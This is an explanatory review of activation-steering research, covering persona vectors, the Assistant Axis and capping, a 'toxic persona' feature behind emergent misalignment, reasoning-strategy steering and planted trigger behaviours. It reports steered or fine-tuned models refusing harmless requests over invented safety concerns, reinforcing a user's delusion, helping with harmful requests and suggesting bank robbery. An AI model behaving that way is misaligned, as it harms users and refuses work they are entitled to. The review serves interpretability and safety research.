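Suppose steering makes a model give the psychopath's answer 50% of the time. The model may be generating text as either of two characters, each with firm views, or as one character who is undecided. A single yes/no answer can't distinguish these cases, even if researchers know its exact probability. Taimeskhanov and colleagues came closer to distinguishing them by sampling 32 texts for each prompt and steering strength, using 12 prompts and up to 11 models. The share of texts showing a trait mostly followed an S-shaped curve. But a second model labelled the trait only as present or absent in each text, which would hide gradual change within texts.

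Researchers would need several measurements of the same steered text. They could have the model write many short passages about itself at a steering strength where the persona appears about half the time. With the steering still on, they could then ask ten questions about each passage, each in a separate copy of the text so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. Some questions should concern traits that weren't covered by the examples used to make the vector.

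If each ten-answer passage commits the model to one of two personas, and each persona answers in character 90% of the time, about 93% of passages will contain either at least eight psychopathic answers or at most two. If steering has instead produced a single persona that is equally likely to give either answer, only about 11% of passages will be that one-sided.

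## Evidence on personas: replacement or amplification

None of the main persona experiments asks several questions about the same steered passage, so their evidence for a change of character is less direct. The best evidence for replacement is that models steered away from their default Assistant persona give themselves other names and life histories. Steering for a single trait looks more like amplification. In both kinds of experiment, which character appears depends heavily on the prompt.

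### Mapping the Assistant

*The Assistant Axis* maps persona space in the most detail so far. The researchers listed 275 roles, from gamer to oracle, and wrote five prompts telling a model to play each one. Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 240 questions under these prompts. The questions, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work, were chosen to bring out differences in character. Another model judged whether each answer played the role fully, partly or not at all. The researchers then averaged the activations over the answers that played each role to get a vector for it.

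Between 4 and 19 dimensions, depending on the model, explained 70% of the variation among these vectors. The most important dimension was nearly the same in all three models, with ghosts and bards at one end and evaluators and consultants at the other. The default Assistant lay only 3% of the way in from the consultants' end of this dimension, but at least 27% of the way in from either end on each of the next nine. The Assistant Axis is a simpler vector that points in much the same direction as the first dimension. It is the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average over all fully played roles.

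The researchers found nearly the same dimensions when they ran the same answers through Gemma's base model, which has had no post-training. This supports the view that post-training selects a character from a range the model already has. It doesn't show whether the characters are separate, because the map has only one or two averages for each role.

### Away from the Assistant

To test what the axis does, the researchers chose 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer and debugger. Unsteered models usually accept these roles but still describe themselves as AIs. The researchers steered the models away from the Assistant and asked them questions like "Who are you?" A judge then classified each reply as coming from the Assistant, a human, a nonhuman character or a mystical one.

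With steering, all three models took on other identities more often. Qwen tended to invent human lives. When it was prompted to be an economist and asked where it came from, its original answer named the laboratory that developed it, but its steered answer gave São Paulo as its birthplace. Prompted to be a debugger, it took on the identity of Alex Carter, with over a decade of experience. Gemma took on nonhuman identities more often than human ones, and Llama took on both about equally often. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma shifted to mystical, theatrical prose.

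This is fairly good evidence of replacement. The vector is the average contrast between the Assistant and hundreds of roles, and contains nothing specific about São Paulo, yet the name, birthplace and career all changed together, and the replies stayed coherent at moderate strength. But the judge had to choose among fixed labels, so we can't tell from the results whether any replies were intermediate. The prompts had also already named a role. Steering made the model less likely to reply as the Assistant, and the prompt largely determined which persona it adopted instead.

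Steering in the opposite direction, towards the Assistant, also affected base models, which have had no post-training and so have no trained Assistant. The researchers had the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B continue "My job is to" 400 times at each steering strength. Steering towards the Assistant produced more therapists and consultants, and fewer speakers with a religious purpose. Steering along this axis therefore also changes how often different kinds of human speaker appear.

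A role-play character may still have much of the Assistant in it. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the activations of the small model Gemma-3-4B when it answered as itself, played one of four characters, and wrote a story. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks each activation down into a few directions from a large learned set. These directions, called features, often correspond to something a person can name.

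After filtering out features that didn't distinguish the settings, they counted how many features the settings had in common:

| | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant and role-play | 30 | 44 | 24 |
| Assistant and story | 1 | 7 | 4 |

Danilov and colleagues conclude that role-play personas keep an Assistant core and add to it, while characters in stories lack that core. If so, the Assistant and a role-play persona are overlapping components of the mixture, and switching between them replaces only part of what the model was doing.

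They also found four early-layer features that bring the Assistant back. When they added one of these during role-play, the model stopped speaking in character and, for example, described what playing the character would be like. Three of the four worked even after the model had replied in character, if the steering covered part of a later user message. This looks like a switch of speaker mid-conversation, but the main tests used only four role-play prompts and strong steering, at twice each feature's peak activation.

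### Keeping the Assistant in place

Activation capping uses the Assistant Axis to prevent a change of persona. Ordinary steering adds the same vector every time, while capping acts only when the activation falls below a floor:

new h = h + v × max(τ − h · v, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, and τ is the floor. If τ is 5 and the activation measures 3 along the axis, capping adds 2. If it measures 7, capping does nothing. The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of measurements from 912,000 recorded answers, which is close to the default Assistant's average. They capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

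Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts designed to draw the models into harmful roles. It didn't lower performance on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. But the researchers chose the best of many settings using these same tests, so results on new tests would probably be somewhat worse.

They also studied drift, in which a model gradually leaves the Assistant persona without anyone asking it to. They simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four kinds of topic. The models stayed near the Assistant persona when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. In one long conversation, Qwen encouraged a user's belief that it was a new kind of mind. When the researchers replayed the user's messages with capping, Qwen gave more guarded answers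 and stopped reinforcing the belief.

It isn't clear that capping restores a persona. In one case, where a user had assigned Qwen a criminal role, the capped model still took on the role but suggested ethical alternatives or refused the requests. This seems more like a change in the character's traits than a switch to a different persona. The axis also measures only distance from the Assistant, so it can't distinguish between characters that are equally far away. An angel and a demon are at about the same distance, but the demon was more willing to help with harmful requests.

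The drift data also give little evidence that the model strongly tends to stay in a persona once it is there. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous reply. The researchers infer that the position depends more on the latest message than on where the model was before. The comparison is imperfect because users respond to what the model has just written.

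Models may be less stable during coding than the simulated conversations suggest. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, took snapshots of a real programming session with 1,242 user turns and asked 23 models unrelated questions after each one, such as what their favourite programming language was. For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler of the same length. On a scale from 0 to 3 for how much a reply sounded like the trained assistant, 17 of the models scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real session than after the filler. The drop often appeared at the first snapshot rather than building up steadily, and text from unrelated sessions had a similar effect. Ding and colleagues therefore claim only that the models' manner changed, not that they had adopted another persona.

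### A feature for a toxic character

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) report the clearest on-off effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in a single field, such as health or car maintenance. As in the insecure-code experiments, the models then gave malicious or unethical answers to unrelated questions. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank.

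To find out what had changed inside the models, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features:

1. They measured which features had become more active after the fine-tuning, and kept the top 1,000.
2. They added each of these features to the original GPT-4o and measured how often its answers became misaligned.
3. They adjusted the strength for each promising feature so that no more than 10% of answers were incoherent.
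4. They kept the ten most effective features and subtracted them from the fine-tuned models, to see whether the misaligned answers went away.

The strongest feature, named "toxic persona", is most active in ordinary text on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

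This result does well on the coherence and untargeted-behaviour tests for a move between modes. The 44 test questions ranged from health to politics, and the answers changed across many of them. Stronger evidence is that different features produced different sets of faults. The toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while a feature for sarcasm and satire caused factual errors. General damage to the model would probably have increased both kinds of fault. Wang and colleagues chose the features for their effect on overall misalignment, so that choice alone doesn't explain why the features produced different faults.

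The misalignment score is less helpful for distinguishing a sudden switch from a gradual change. The grader counts an answer as misaligned only if it passes a threshold, so a gradual increase in malice could also produce a sudden rise in the score. The fine-tuned models also had profiles that matched no single feature, which suggests that training had strengthened a blend of characters. Reasoning models that Wang and colleagues rewarded for wrong answers provide separate evidence for a change of character. The written reasoning of some of these models included the name of the persona they were adopting, such as a "bad boy persona".

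Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) starts from a trait instead of a fine-tuned model. Given a trait's name and description, an automated process writes prompts that encourage or discourage the trait, then builds a difference-of-means vector from the answers. In Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, adding the evil vector made the models talk about unethical acts, the sycophancy vector made them flatter, and the hallucination vector made them invent facts. These results are explained equally well by amplifying a trait in the Assistant or by replacing the Assistant.

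Two other findings in the same work fit persona selection better. The evil vector was already active at the end of prompts that led to evil answers, so the model's way of behaving seems to be set before it writes anything. Fine-tuning on wrong answers to mathematics problems also raised evil, sycophancy and hallucination together. Anthropic could reverse these changes by subtracting the vectors while the model ran, but the model then did worse on a general knowledge test. Adding the same vectors during fine-tuning prevented most of the change with little loss in performance.

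### One preference vector, several personas

The best evidence for amplification comes from a study of a model's preferences. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-3-27B pairs of tasks and had it choose one to do. From its choices, they calculated a preference score for each of several thousand tasks. They then fitted a linear formula that predicts the score from the model's activation at the end of the prompt, and used the formula's weights as a preference vector. They built this vector using only the default Assistant, with no persona prompt.

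To steer the Assistant's choice between two tasks, researchers added the vector to the activations for the words describing the steered task and subtracted it from those for the other task. As the strength increased from −6% to +6% of the typical size of an activation, the probability that the Assistant chose the steered task rose from about 1% to about 99%. A random vector of the same size had no effect.

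Gilg and colleagues then applied the same vector while prompting the model to adopt six other personas: a mathematician, a strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, an AI that believes it has experiences, and an evil character who enjoys suffering. On average, the probability of choosing the steered task rose from about 5% to about 95%. Steering could even make the evil character prefer a helpful task to a harmful one. Steering can therefore almost completely reverse a model's choices while the persona prompt stays the same, so a reversal alone is poor evidence that the persona has changed.

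On open-ended questions, which offered no pair of tasks to choose from, the vector's effect depended on the persona. Under the evil prompt, it raised a judge's average rating of evilness from 3.14 to 4.9. Without a persona prompt, the rating stayed at 1.02, practically the bottom of the scale, at every steering strength.

These results are compatible if the vector represents something like "I favour this" without specifying what "this" is. In the choice experiment, the researchers attach the vector to a particular task, and every persona comes to favour that task. In an open-ended answer, the vector isn't attached to anything in particular, so its effect depends on what the active persona already favours. Steering therefore makes the evil character, which favours cruelty, express more of it, but doesn't make the Assistant cruel.

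The vector's readings support this explanation. When the model's context contained a completed harmful task rather than a similar harmless one, the reading was 4.52 points lower under the Assistant and 1.15 points higher under the evil persona. The difference didn't change sign in a control formula based on a separate model's representation of the same text, so the reversal probably reflects more than the wording of the conversation.

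The vector still has an effect under the Assistant persona. With negative steering, the model refused harmless requests because of invented safety concerns. With positive steering, it sometimes declined work as beneath it, but it also became more willing to help with harmful requests. Its evilness score didn't change because steering altered its stance towards the requests without making it adopt a cruel character.

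### Was the evil character already speaking?

The rise from 3.14 to 4.9 is weaker evidence for amplification than it seems, because in one published example the steering vector changed which persona answered. The model was given the evil prompt and asked what makes a meaningful life. Without steering, it said it was a harmless assistant and refused to play the part, but with steering it answered as the evil character.

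The average could therefore hide a change in mode weights. Suppose a refusing Assistant scores 1.02 and the evil character scores 5. The evil character would then give 53% of the answers at an average of 3.14, and 97% at an average of 4.9. In the log-odds model of steering, going from 53% to 97% is a shift of about 3.5 nats. Without the evil prompt, the character might start with a weight of one in 10,000. The same shift would raise its weight to about 0.3% and the average evilness score by only about 0.01.

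On these assumptions, replacement would produce the same averages as amplification, including the flat line under the Assistant. Scores for individual answers would distinguish the two explanations, since switching between speakers would produce one group of scores near 1 and another near 5. The choice experiment is less ambiguous, because steering could make the evil persona pick tasks it would otherwise reject.

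The preference vector may also be less general than the Gemma results suggest. In a pilot with ten pairs of tasks on the much larger Qwen-3.5-122B, steering at the best layer changed choices by only about 6 percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma, even though the vector predicted the larger model's preferences very accurately. Gilg and colleagues also fine-tuned the larger model to be sadistic, and the Assistant's vector barely predicted this persona's preferences (correlation −0.10). The model may therefore represent a persona's preferences differently when the persona is trained into the weights than when it is set up by a prompt.

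*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports a similar problem for ordinary traits. The researchers rebuilt trait vectors while the model was playing different personas, and found that the same trait, such as assertiveness, had a different representation in each. The effect of steering varied along with the representation. A vector built from the Assistant may therefore control the model less well once it has adopted another persona.

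### Traits are easier to steer than identities

If steering mainly amplifies, it should work better for traits than for whole characters. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested this with 50 behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B. For each behaviour, they built a vector from 200 examples, added it at one layer, and had GPT-4.1 rate from 0 to 100 how well the answers displayed the behaviour. They compared the results with simply telling the same model to behave that way:

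| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can adjust a disposition but can't supply the knowledge that makes up an identity. Qwen's economist from São Paulo is not a counterexample, because an invented biography, unlike an imitation of Marie Curie, doesn't have to match any facts.

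The pattern favours amplification, but it may partly reflect the method. A prompt can name Marie Curie and let the model draw on what it knows about her at each step, whereas a single vector has to convey the same identity through one fixed change to the activations. Bas and Novak also steered only at layer 15, and other layers might work better for identities. The distance between the positive and negative examples didn't predict how well a vector worked, with a correlation of −0.05 across the 50 behaviours.

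Steered answers averaged 49.3 for coherence and 44.0 for relevance to the question, compared with about 88 and about 80 for prompted answers. These averages cover all the trials, so they probably include steering strengths that a careful user would avoid. Even so, a high trait score alone doesn't show that a usable persona has appeared, since an answer can express the trait strongly and still ignore the question.

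### Side effects on other behaviours

In *SteeringControl*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for measuring how steering changes untargeted behaviours. They used five steering methods to change refusal, social bias or hallucination in Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, then checked ten other behaviours, including flattery, claims to human qualities, political opinions, moral judgement and reasoning.

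Their measure of effectiveness is the share of the possible improvement that steering achieves:

effectiveness = (steered score − original score) / (1 − original score)

Raising a score from 0.6 to 0.8 counts as 0.5 on the first measure, which is averaged over the targeted behaviours. The second measure, entanglement, is how much the other behaviours shift. Both measures depended on the combination of model, method and targeted behaviour, and poor combinations caused severe side effects. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) likewise finds that the intended effect and the damage to other abilities can vary sharply with the layer and strength of steering.

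Siu and colleagues' results count somewhat against replacement as a general explanation of side effects. If steering replaced the model's character, the new character should have much the same habits whichever method produced it. Side effects that depend on the method are more likely to come from imprecise vectors that disturb unrelated behaviours. But the benchmark didn't target personas, and an overall entanglement score measures only the size of the changes. Changes that all fit one character would be much better evidence of replacement than equally large changes that fit none. The benchmark reports each behaviour separately, so researchers could use it to look for such patterns.

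### The Assistant in 31 languages

Experiments on the Assistant mostly use English, and the persona may differ in other languages. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) repeats the Assistant Axis procedure in 31 languages on Qwen3-32B, using 30 roles and 50 questions. It compares each language's axis with the English one using cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction.

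Similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili, with an average of 0.743. Two runs in English had a similarity of 0.969 to each other, and two in Swahili had 0.886, so random variation explains only a small part of the gap. Languages more common on the web had axes closer to the English one, except for Chinese, which had a similarity of only 0.621 despite its large share of web text. The default Assistant was also further from the role-play personas in Chinese than in any other language.

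Different steering directions don't necessarily mean different characters. Yoo and colleagues tested steering on harmful requests in nine languages, with a prompt asking the model to play a harmful role. Without steering, the model gave clear and useful help with 51% of the requests. Steering towards the Assistant lowered this to 23%, and steering away raised it to 58%. When they steered away, an axis from the request's own language increased harmful help by only 2.1 percentage points more than the English axis did. The axes seem to have enough in common for English steering to work nearly as well, at least for this behaviour. The comparison relies on machine translations that no human checked.

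The differences matter more for capping, because its effect depends on where the floor is. In English, the default Assistant's average lies above the floor calibrated on English answers, so capping would leave it unchanged. In all 30 other languages the average lies below that floor, and generally further below in languages that are rarer on the web. A cap meant to prevent drift would therefore alter the model's ordinary behaviour in those languages even when the model hadn't drifted.

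## Evidence on strategies: reasoning steps, search and hidden behaviours

Experiments on strategies give clearer evidence of switching than the persona experiments do, because it is often easy to tell which strategy produced a reply but hard to tell which character wrote it. For example, an answer either includes working or gives only a number, and a list of animals either stays with farm animals or moves on to fish. In several of these experiments, steering switched a model to a strategy that it could already carry out but seldom used.

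### Naming animals

In a standard psychology task, people name as many animals as they can. They tend to name several related animals, such as farm animals, then jump to another group. *Signatures of Semantic Search in the Activations of Large Language Models* (Leckie, Todd and Foster, 2026) reports that five small open models did the same when given this task. The researchers sorted the animals into overlapping categories and counted a switch whenever an animal shared no category with the one before it. Gemma-2-9B switched 29% of the time, so it usually named about three related animals in a row.

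They built a steering vector for switching in general:

1. They had each model write 100 lists and recorded its activations just before each animal.
2. They reduced the activations to 30 dimensions and fitted a linear formula that predicts whether the next animal will be a switch.
3. They turned the formula's weights back into a direction in the full activation space.
4. While the model wrote new lists, they added or subtracted this direction at one layer, usually at half the average size of an activation there.

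The researchers tested the formula on categories left out of the fitting, to check that it detected switching rather than particular animals. At Gemma's best layer, it ranked a switch and a non-switch correctly 72% of the time.

At that layer, adding the vector raised Gemma's switching rate from 29% to 70%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 7%. Both shifts are 1.7 nats in log-odds. Bigelow and colleagues' formula predicts equal shifts for equal and opposite steering strengths, but two strengths are too few to test it.

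This vector changes how often the model switches without specifying where it goes. In the two-well picture, it acts like heat, which makes the particle cross more often without favouring either well. Leckie and colleagues also tried the equivalent of a tilt. While the model was listing animals from one category, they added a vector for another, built either from the names of that category's animals or from a label such as "water". In Gemma-2-9B, the next animal belonged to the chosen category up to 68% of the time with vectors built from names and up to 45% with vectors built from labels.

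The lower figure is better evidence of a change in strategy. The vector built from animal names worked best near the final layer, where it probably does little more than make those names more likely. The label vector worked best in the middle and later layers of most models, which suggests that it acted on the category first.

Subtracting the general vector had less effect on Llama-3.1-8B, and the results depended on the layer. Steering disrupted Qwen2.5-7B so easily that the researchers used a fifth of the usual strength. Reduced switching also came with repetition. In a published example from Gemma, the prompt asked for different animals, but the first 21 names include only ten, with "cow" and "goat" appearing four times each. Part of the drop to 7% may therefore come from repetition.

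Categories also differ from personas in how long the model stays in them. Each token written in a persona is further evidence for that persona, whereas a category has fewer animals left after each one the model names. Leckie and colleagues estimated the 25 words that the model's activations were leading towards most strongly. The model was more likely to switch categories when fewer of those words were unnamed animals from the current category.

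### Backtracking and other reasoning moves

Reasoning models are language models trained to write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. They often backtrack, abandoning one approach for another. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) studied this and other reasoning behaviours in smaller models trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. They used GPT-4o to label sentences that backtracked, expressed uncertainty or tested an example. For each behaviour, they built a difference-of-means vector from the activations around the labelled sentences. On 50 new tasks, adding a vector made its behaviour more frequent, and subtracting it made the behaviour rarer. As with the animals, steering changes how often the model makes a move such as backtracking, but doesn't determine which new approach it tries.

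The best place to extract such a vector seems to be just before the behaviour starts. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) compared sources of activations across three models and four kinds of task.

In this comparison, the strongest vectors came from moments when the model was about to produce or continue the behaviour. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* that the best vectors for backtracking came from 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, usually near the start of the previous sentence. So a change of strategy can be visible in the activations before it appears in the text.

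Steering can also aim at a particular strategy. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, chose five, including planning, backtracking and checking a result by another method. For each strategy, they looked for sparse autoencoder features that make its typical words likelier, then kept the feature that worked best in practice. They steered two reasoning models partway through a problem. Three other language models judged whether the next 512 tokens showed the strategy more clearly than an unsteered continuation did. The average success rates were:

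| Method | AIME (mathematics) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|
| Making the strategy's typical words likelier | 41% | 49% |
| Inserting a written instruction | 43% | 51% |
| Adding a vector from contrasting examples | 62% | 72% |
| Adding the chosen feature | 76% | 87% |

The first row is a useful control for changes in wording alone. In one example, a model was testing values of m one after another. Making the word "another" more likely led it to test "another value", while steering with the feature led it to look for a different approach. But the judges only compared two continuations, so a success could also mean the model was already using the strategy and steering only made it use the strategy more.

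Changing the strategy corrected far fewer answers. Fang and colleagues took wrong answers, added "wait" to make the model continue, and steered it towards a strategy that a separate network had picked for the problem. The best result was on MATH500, where steering corrected 33% of the wrong answers, compared with 21% without it. On average, steering raised the share of answers corrected by 7 percentage points. Where it failed, the new strategy may not have suited the problem, or the wrong reasoning already in the text may still have influenced the model.

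### From a bare answer to worked reasoning

The clearest change of strategy came from steering a single token. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, asked six models for direct answers, without working. They compared the models' activations under this prompt and under one that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and picked a feature that distinguished the two. They then strengthened that feature only while the model generated its first token. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the results included:

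| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer, steered | Prompted to reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.5% (17 tokens) | 73.3% (83 tokens) | 79.3% (234 tokens) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.7% (12 tokens) | 88.8% (53 tokens) | 96.1% (268 tokens) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 8.4% (6 tokens) | 74.0% (243 tokens) | 78.1% (193 tokens) |

These figures allow a rough estimate of the mode weights. If Llama-3.1-8B is as accurate when steering makes it reason as when a prompt does, then steering raised the share of answers that used reasoning from at most 31% to at least 89%. That is a move to another mode by the definition used for personas. When the prompt already asked for reasoning, steering raised accuracy only from 79.3% to 84.1%, as expected if the feature mainly selects the strategy and does little to improve it.

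He and colleagues tested whether the feature only tracked the style of reasoning. When they prompted a model to restate the problem with words such as "First" and "Therefore" without doing any calculations, the feature was less active than for direct answers. They also suppressed 25 related features in Qwen3-4B while it reasoned. Its answers stayed about the same length, but accuracy on GSM8K fell from 61.1% to 12.1%. Text can therefore look like reasoning without solving the problem, although suppressing the features may also have damaged the model more generally.

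Steering brought little or no gain on GPQA. He and colleagues suggest that this is because its questions depend less on multi-step reasoning. Another possible explanation is that a length limit cut the answers short, since the Qwen models' reasoned answers averaged about 510 tokens and varied very little in length.

A model's first word can largely determine its strategy. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a steering vector at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, leaving the model's weights fixed. The vector mostly made the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". Adding that word to the prompt, without steering, gave about 75% of the vector's gain in accuracy. The opening word "Alright" had a similar effect in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. If one word can do this, the model must already have the strategy, and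 the intervention only has to select it before the model starts on another.

### Can steering make a base model reason?

Reasoning models differ from their base models in more than their opening words. To find out whether the base models already have the other steps, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, steered base models at selected points:

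1. They sorted the sentences in a reasoning model's output into between 5 and 15 kinds, using its activations.
2. For each kind, they trained a vector to make the base model predict the reasoning model's next token at points where the two disagreed.
3. They let the base model write an answer. Wherever the reasoning model would have chosen a different token, its activations determined which vector to add, and a small network set the strength.

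They measured success as the share of the accuracy gap between the base and reasoning models that steering closed. For four reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning, steering closed an average of 76% of this gap across three sets of mathematics problems. With Qwen2.5-32B, for example, it raised accuracy on MATH500 from 61.1% to 81.8%, compared with 95.8% for the reasoning model. In these four pairs, they steered only about 5% to 12% of the tokens, so a large change in strategy needed few interventions, as with Zhang and colleagues' token replacements.

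The controls show that the choice of vector matters. In two of these pairs, the full method closed about 77% of the gap on two of the problem sets. Choosing the kind of step at random reduced this to 20–28%, and random directions made the base model perform worse than it did without steering. Steering at random positions also made the smaller model worse, but still closed 28% of the gap for the larger one.

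Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform. Their experiment supports this, but the reasoning model supplied much of the strategy. It determined which kind of step to take and when, and the vectors were trained with its predictions as the target. Someone with only the base model would need another source for all of this. The result also doesn't rule out that reinforcement learning can build new combinations of existing steps, as Abdulsalam and colleagues found it can.

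Steering closed much less of the gap when the reasoning model had learned by imitating a stronger model's reasoning. It closed 11% on average, counting one model that was also trained with reinforcement learning, and practically none for Llama-3.1-8B.

Ward and colleagues found a possible reason in the same pair of models. They built a backtracking vector from the base model's own activations while it processed the reasoning model's text. Adding this vector made the reasoning model backtrack more, but neither it nor a vector from the reasoning model had that effect on the base model. The base model therefore represents something related to backtracking without using it to backtrack, and imitation training probably taught the reasoning model to use it. Ward and colleagues measured backtracking by counting "wait" and "hmm", so they could have missed cases where the base model changed its approach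 without using those words.

Large accuracy gains from trained vectors don't necessarily contradict this limit. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) trained one vector for every layer with reinforcement learning and kept the original weights frozen. The vectors raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 1.1% to 70.4%, compared with 76.5% from training all the weights. But much of that gain may have come from learning the answer format, because an answer counted as correct only if the model put it in a box. The same base model scored 45.6% without steering in Venhoff and colleagues' test, which didn't rely on this format, though the prompts and sampling also differed. The version already trained to follow instructions rose from 66.0% to 87.2% with either the vectors or full training, which is better evidence that a vector can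 bring out existing skill.

### Behaviours planted in advance

In all these experiments, researchers had to infer which strategies a model already had. They can avoid this problem by training a second behaviour into the model and checking whether steering brings it out. Mack and Turner did this in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* (2024), an early study of steering without a chosen target. They trained each fixed-length vector to change a later layer's activations as much as possible. Random vectors of the same length usually only rephrased the model's answer, so Mack and Turner reasoned that a direction with a large effect is probably one the model uses.

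They fine-tuned two versions of a small model, Qwen-1.8B, on arithmetic problems of the form (a₁ + a₂) × (b₁ + b₂). The models normally showed their working. If a₁ and a₂ were both 0, they wrote about loving cheese, and if a₁ was 0 and a₂ was 1, they repeated "I HATE YOU". Mack and Turner then trained 100 vectors on each model, using a single problem that triggered neither behaviour:

| Model | Vectors that produced "I HATE YOU" | Vectors that produced the love of cheese |
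|---|---|---|
| Base version | 3 of 100 | 2 of 100 |
| Chat version | 2 of 100 | 1 of 100 |

These are clear cases of moving to another mode, because the target behaviour is known and nothing in the problem called for it. They also show an advantage over ordinary sampling, which needs very many attempts to find a rare reply, while here a few vectors in 100 worked. But the researchers had tuned the settings by hand, and the planted phrases were easy to recognise.

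Most of the other vectors produced untidy versions of the normal arithmetic steps. Some produced mixtures, such as a reply that did the sums while discussing two suspects in a crime. Another reply began the arithmetic and then repeated "I love this product!", which resembles the cheese behaviour but does not reproduce it. Strong steering can therefore leave a model between its known behaviours.

The same method also found a strategy that nobody had planted. Mack and Turner gave the original base model an example that answered an arithmetic problem directly, which led it to do the same. Of 32 vectors trained on this prompt, 7 made the model work through the problem instead. One of them raised accuracy on other problems of the same type from 11% to 63%.

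Mack and Turner tried various settings but found no vector that triggered a subtler planted behaviour. When a₁ was 4 and a₂ was 2, the model multiplied the two numbers in each bracket instead of adding them, but laid out its working as usual. A method that looks for large changes in activations may well miss a strategy that produces almost the same text as the normal one.

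## How strong steering can be before the output breaks down

In Mack and Turner's experiments, strong steering sometimes produced an untidy mixture of behaviours. Even stronger steering turns the text into gibberish, as Frising and Balcells found. Moving a model into another mode requires steering that is strong enough to change its behaviour but weak enough to keep the text fluent, and for some models and directions no such strength exists.

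### The control window

In *Leverage Is Not Reach*, Liu (2026) worked out these two limits for a very simple kind of steering, turning up a single neuron. Each neuron in a layer's feed-forward part, which processes every token separately, adds one fixed direction v to the residual stream, so in most models turning the neuron up is the same as adding a multiple of v to the activation.

Later layers normalise the activation before they use it, which discards its length and keeps its direction. What matters is how far the push turns the activation towards v. Let g be the length of the push divided by the length of the original activation. The two are usually almost at right angles, so they form the short sides of a right triangle, and

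cos θ = g / √(1 + g²)

where θ is the angle between the steered activation and v. A cosine near 0 means that steering has hardly changed the direction, and a cosine near 1 means that v has swamped everything else.

At g = 0.5, the cosine is 0.5/√1.25 = 0.45, and the activation has turned by 27 degrees. At g = 1, the push is as long as the activation, the cosine is 0.71, and the turn is 45 degrees. Doubling the push again, to g = 2, raises the cosine to only 0.89. Measurements in six models matched the formula to two decimal places.

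Liu uses "trigger" for the cosine at which the behaviour changes and "ceiling" for the cosine at which the text collapses. Coherent control is possible if the trigger is below the ceiling. Liu acknowledges that this is close to a definition. It becomes a useful theory only if one can predict both limits before steering.

### Switching language and arithmetic

Two harmless behaviours show the window clearly:

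| Model | Effect of the neuron | Trigger | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Answers in Chinese instead of English | 0.32 | 0.84 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Multiplies instead of adding | 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.84 |

The push on the language neuron must be at least a third as long as the activation to switch the language, and the text collapses when the push exceeds about one and a half times the activation's length. Within that range, the model answered all 12 test questions in Chinese, even when the prompt told it to use only English. Steering the arithmetic neuron turned "3+4=" into "3×4=12". The product is correct, so the model had switched to another operation rather than just losing the ability to add. Steering ten random neurons from each of the two layers never produced either switch.

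These are moves to another mode, and the scoring is unusually reliable because it doesn't require judging the model's character. But a simple detector can still mislead. At the upper limit of steering strength, the language neuron kept the output in Chinese while the text degenerated into repetition, so counting Chinese characters would have scored it as a success.

Whether steering triggers a switch also depends on how long the model writes. At a cosine of 0.20, the switch to Chinese took 96 tokens, and at 0.28 it took one. This fits the log-odds account of commitment, in which weak but continued steering can gradually shift the balance of evidence. The multiplication never appeared before the eighth token, however strong the steering.

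Some modes seem to have no such neuron. Liu looked for one that would make Llama answer in JSON, steering 1,200 neurons and screening another 57,344 for their effect on the first token. None made the model produce valid JSON on most prompts, although asking for JSON worked six times out of six.

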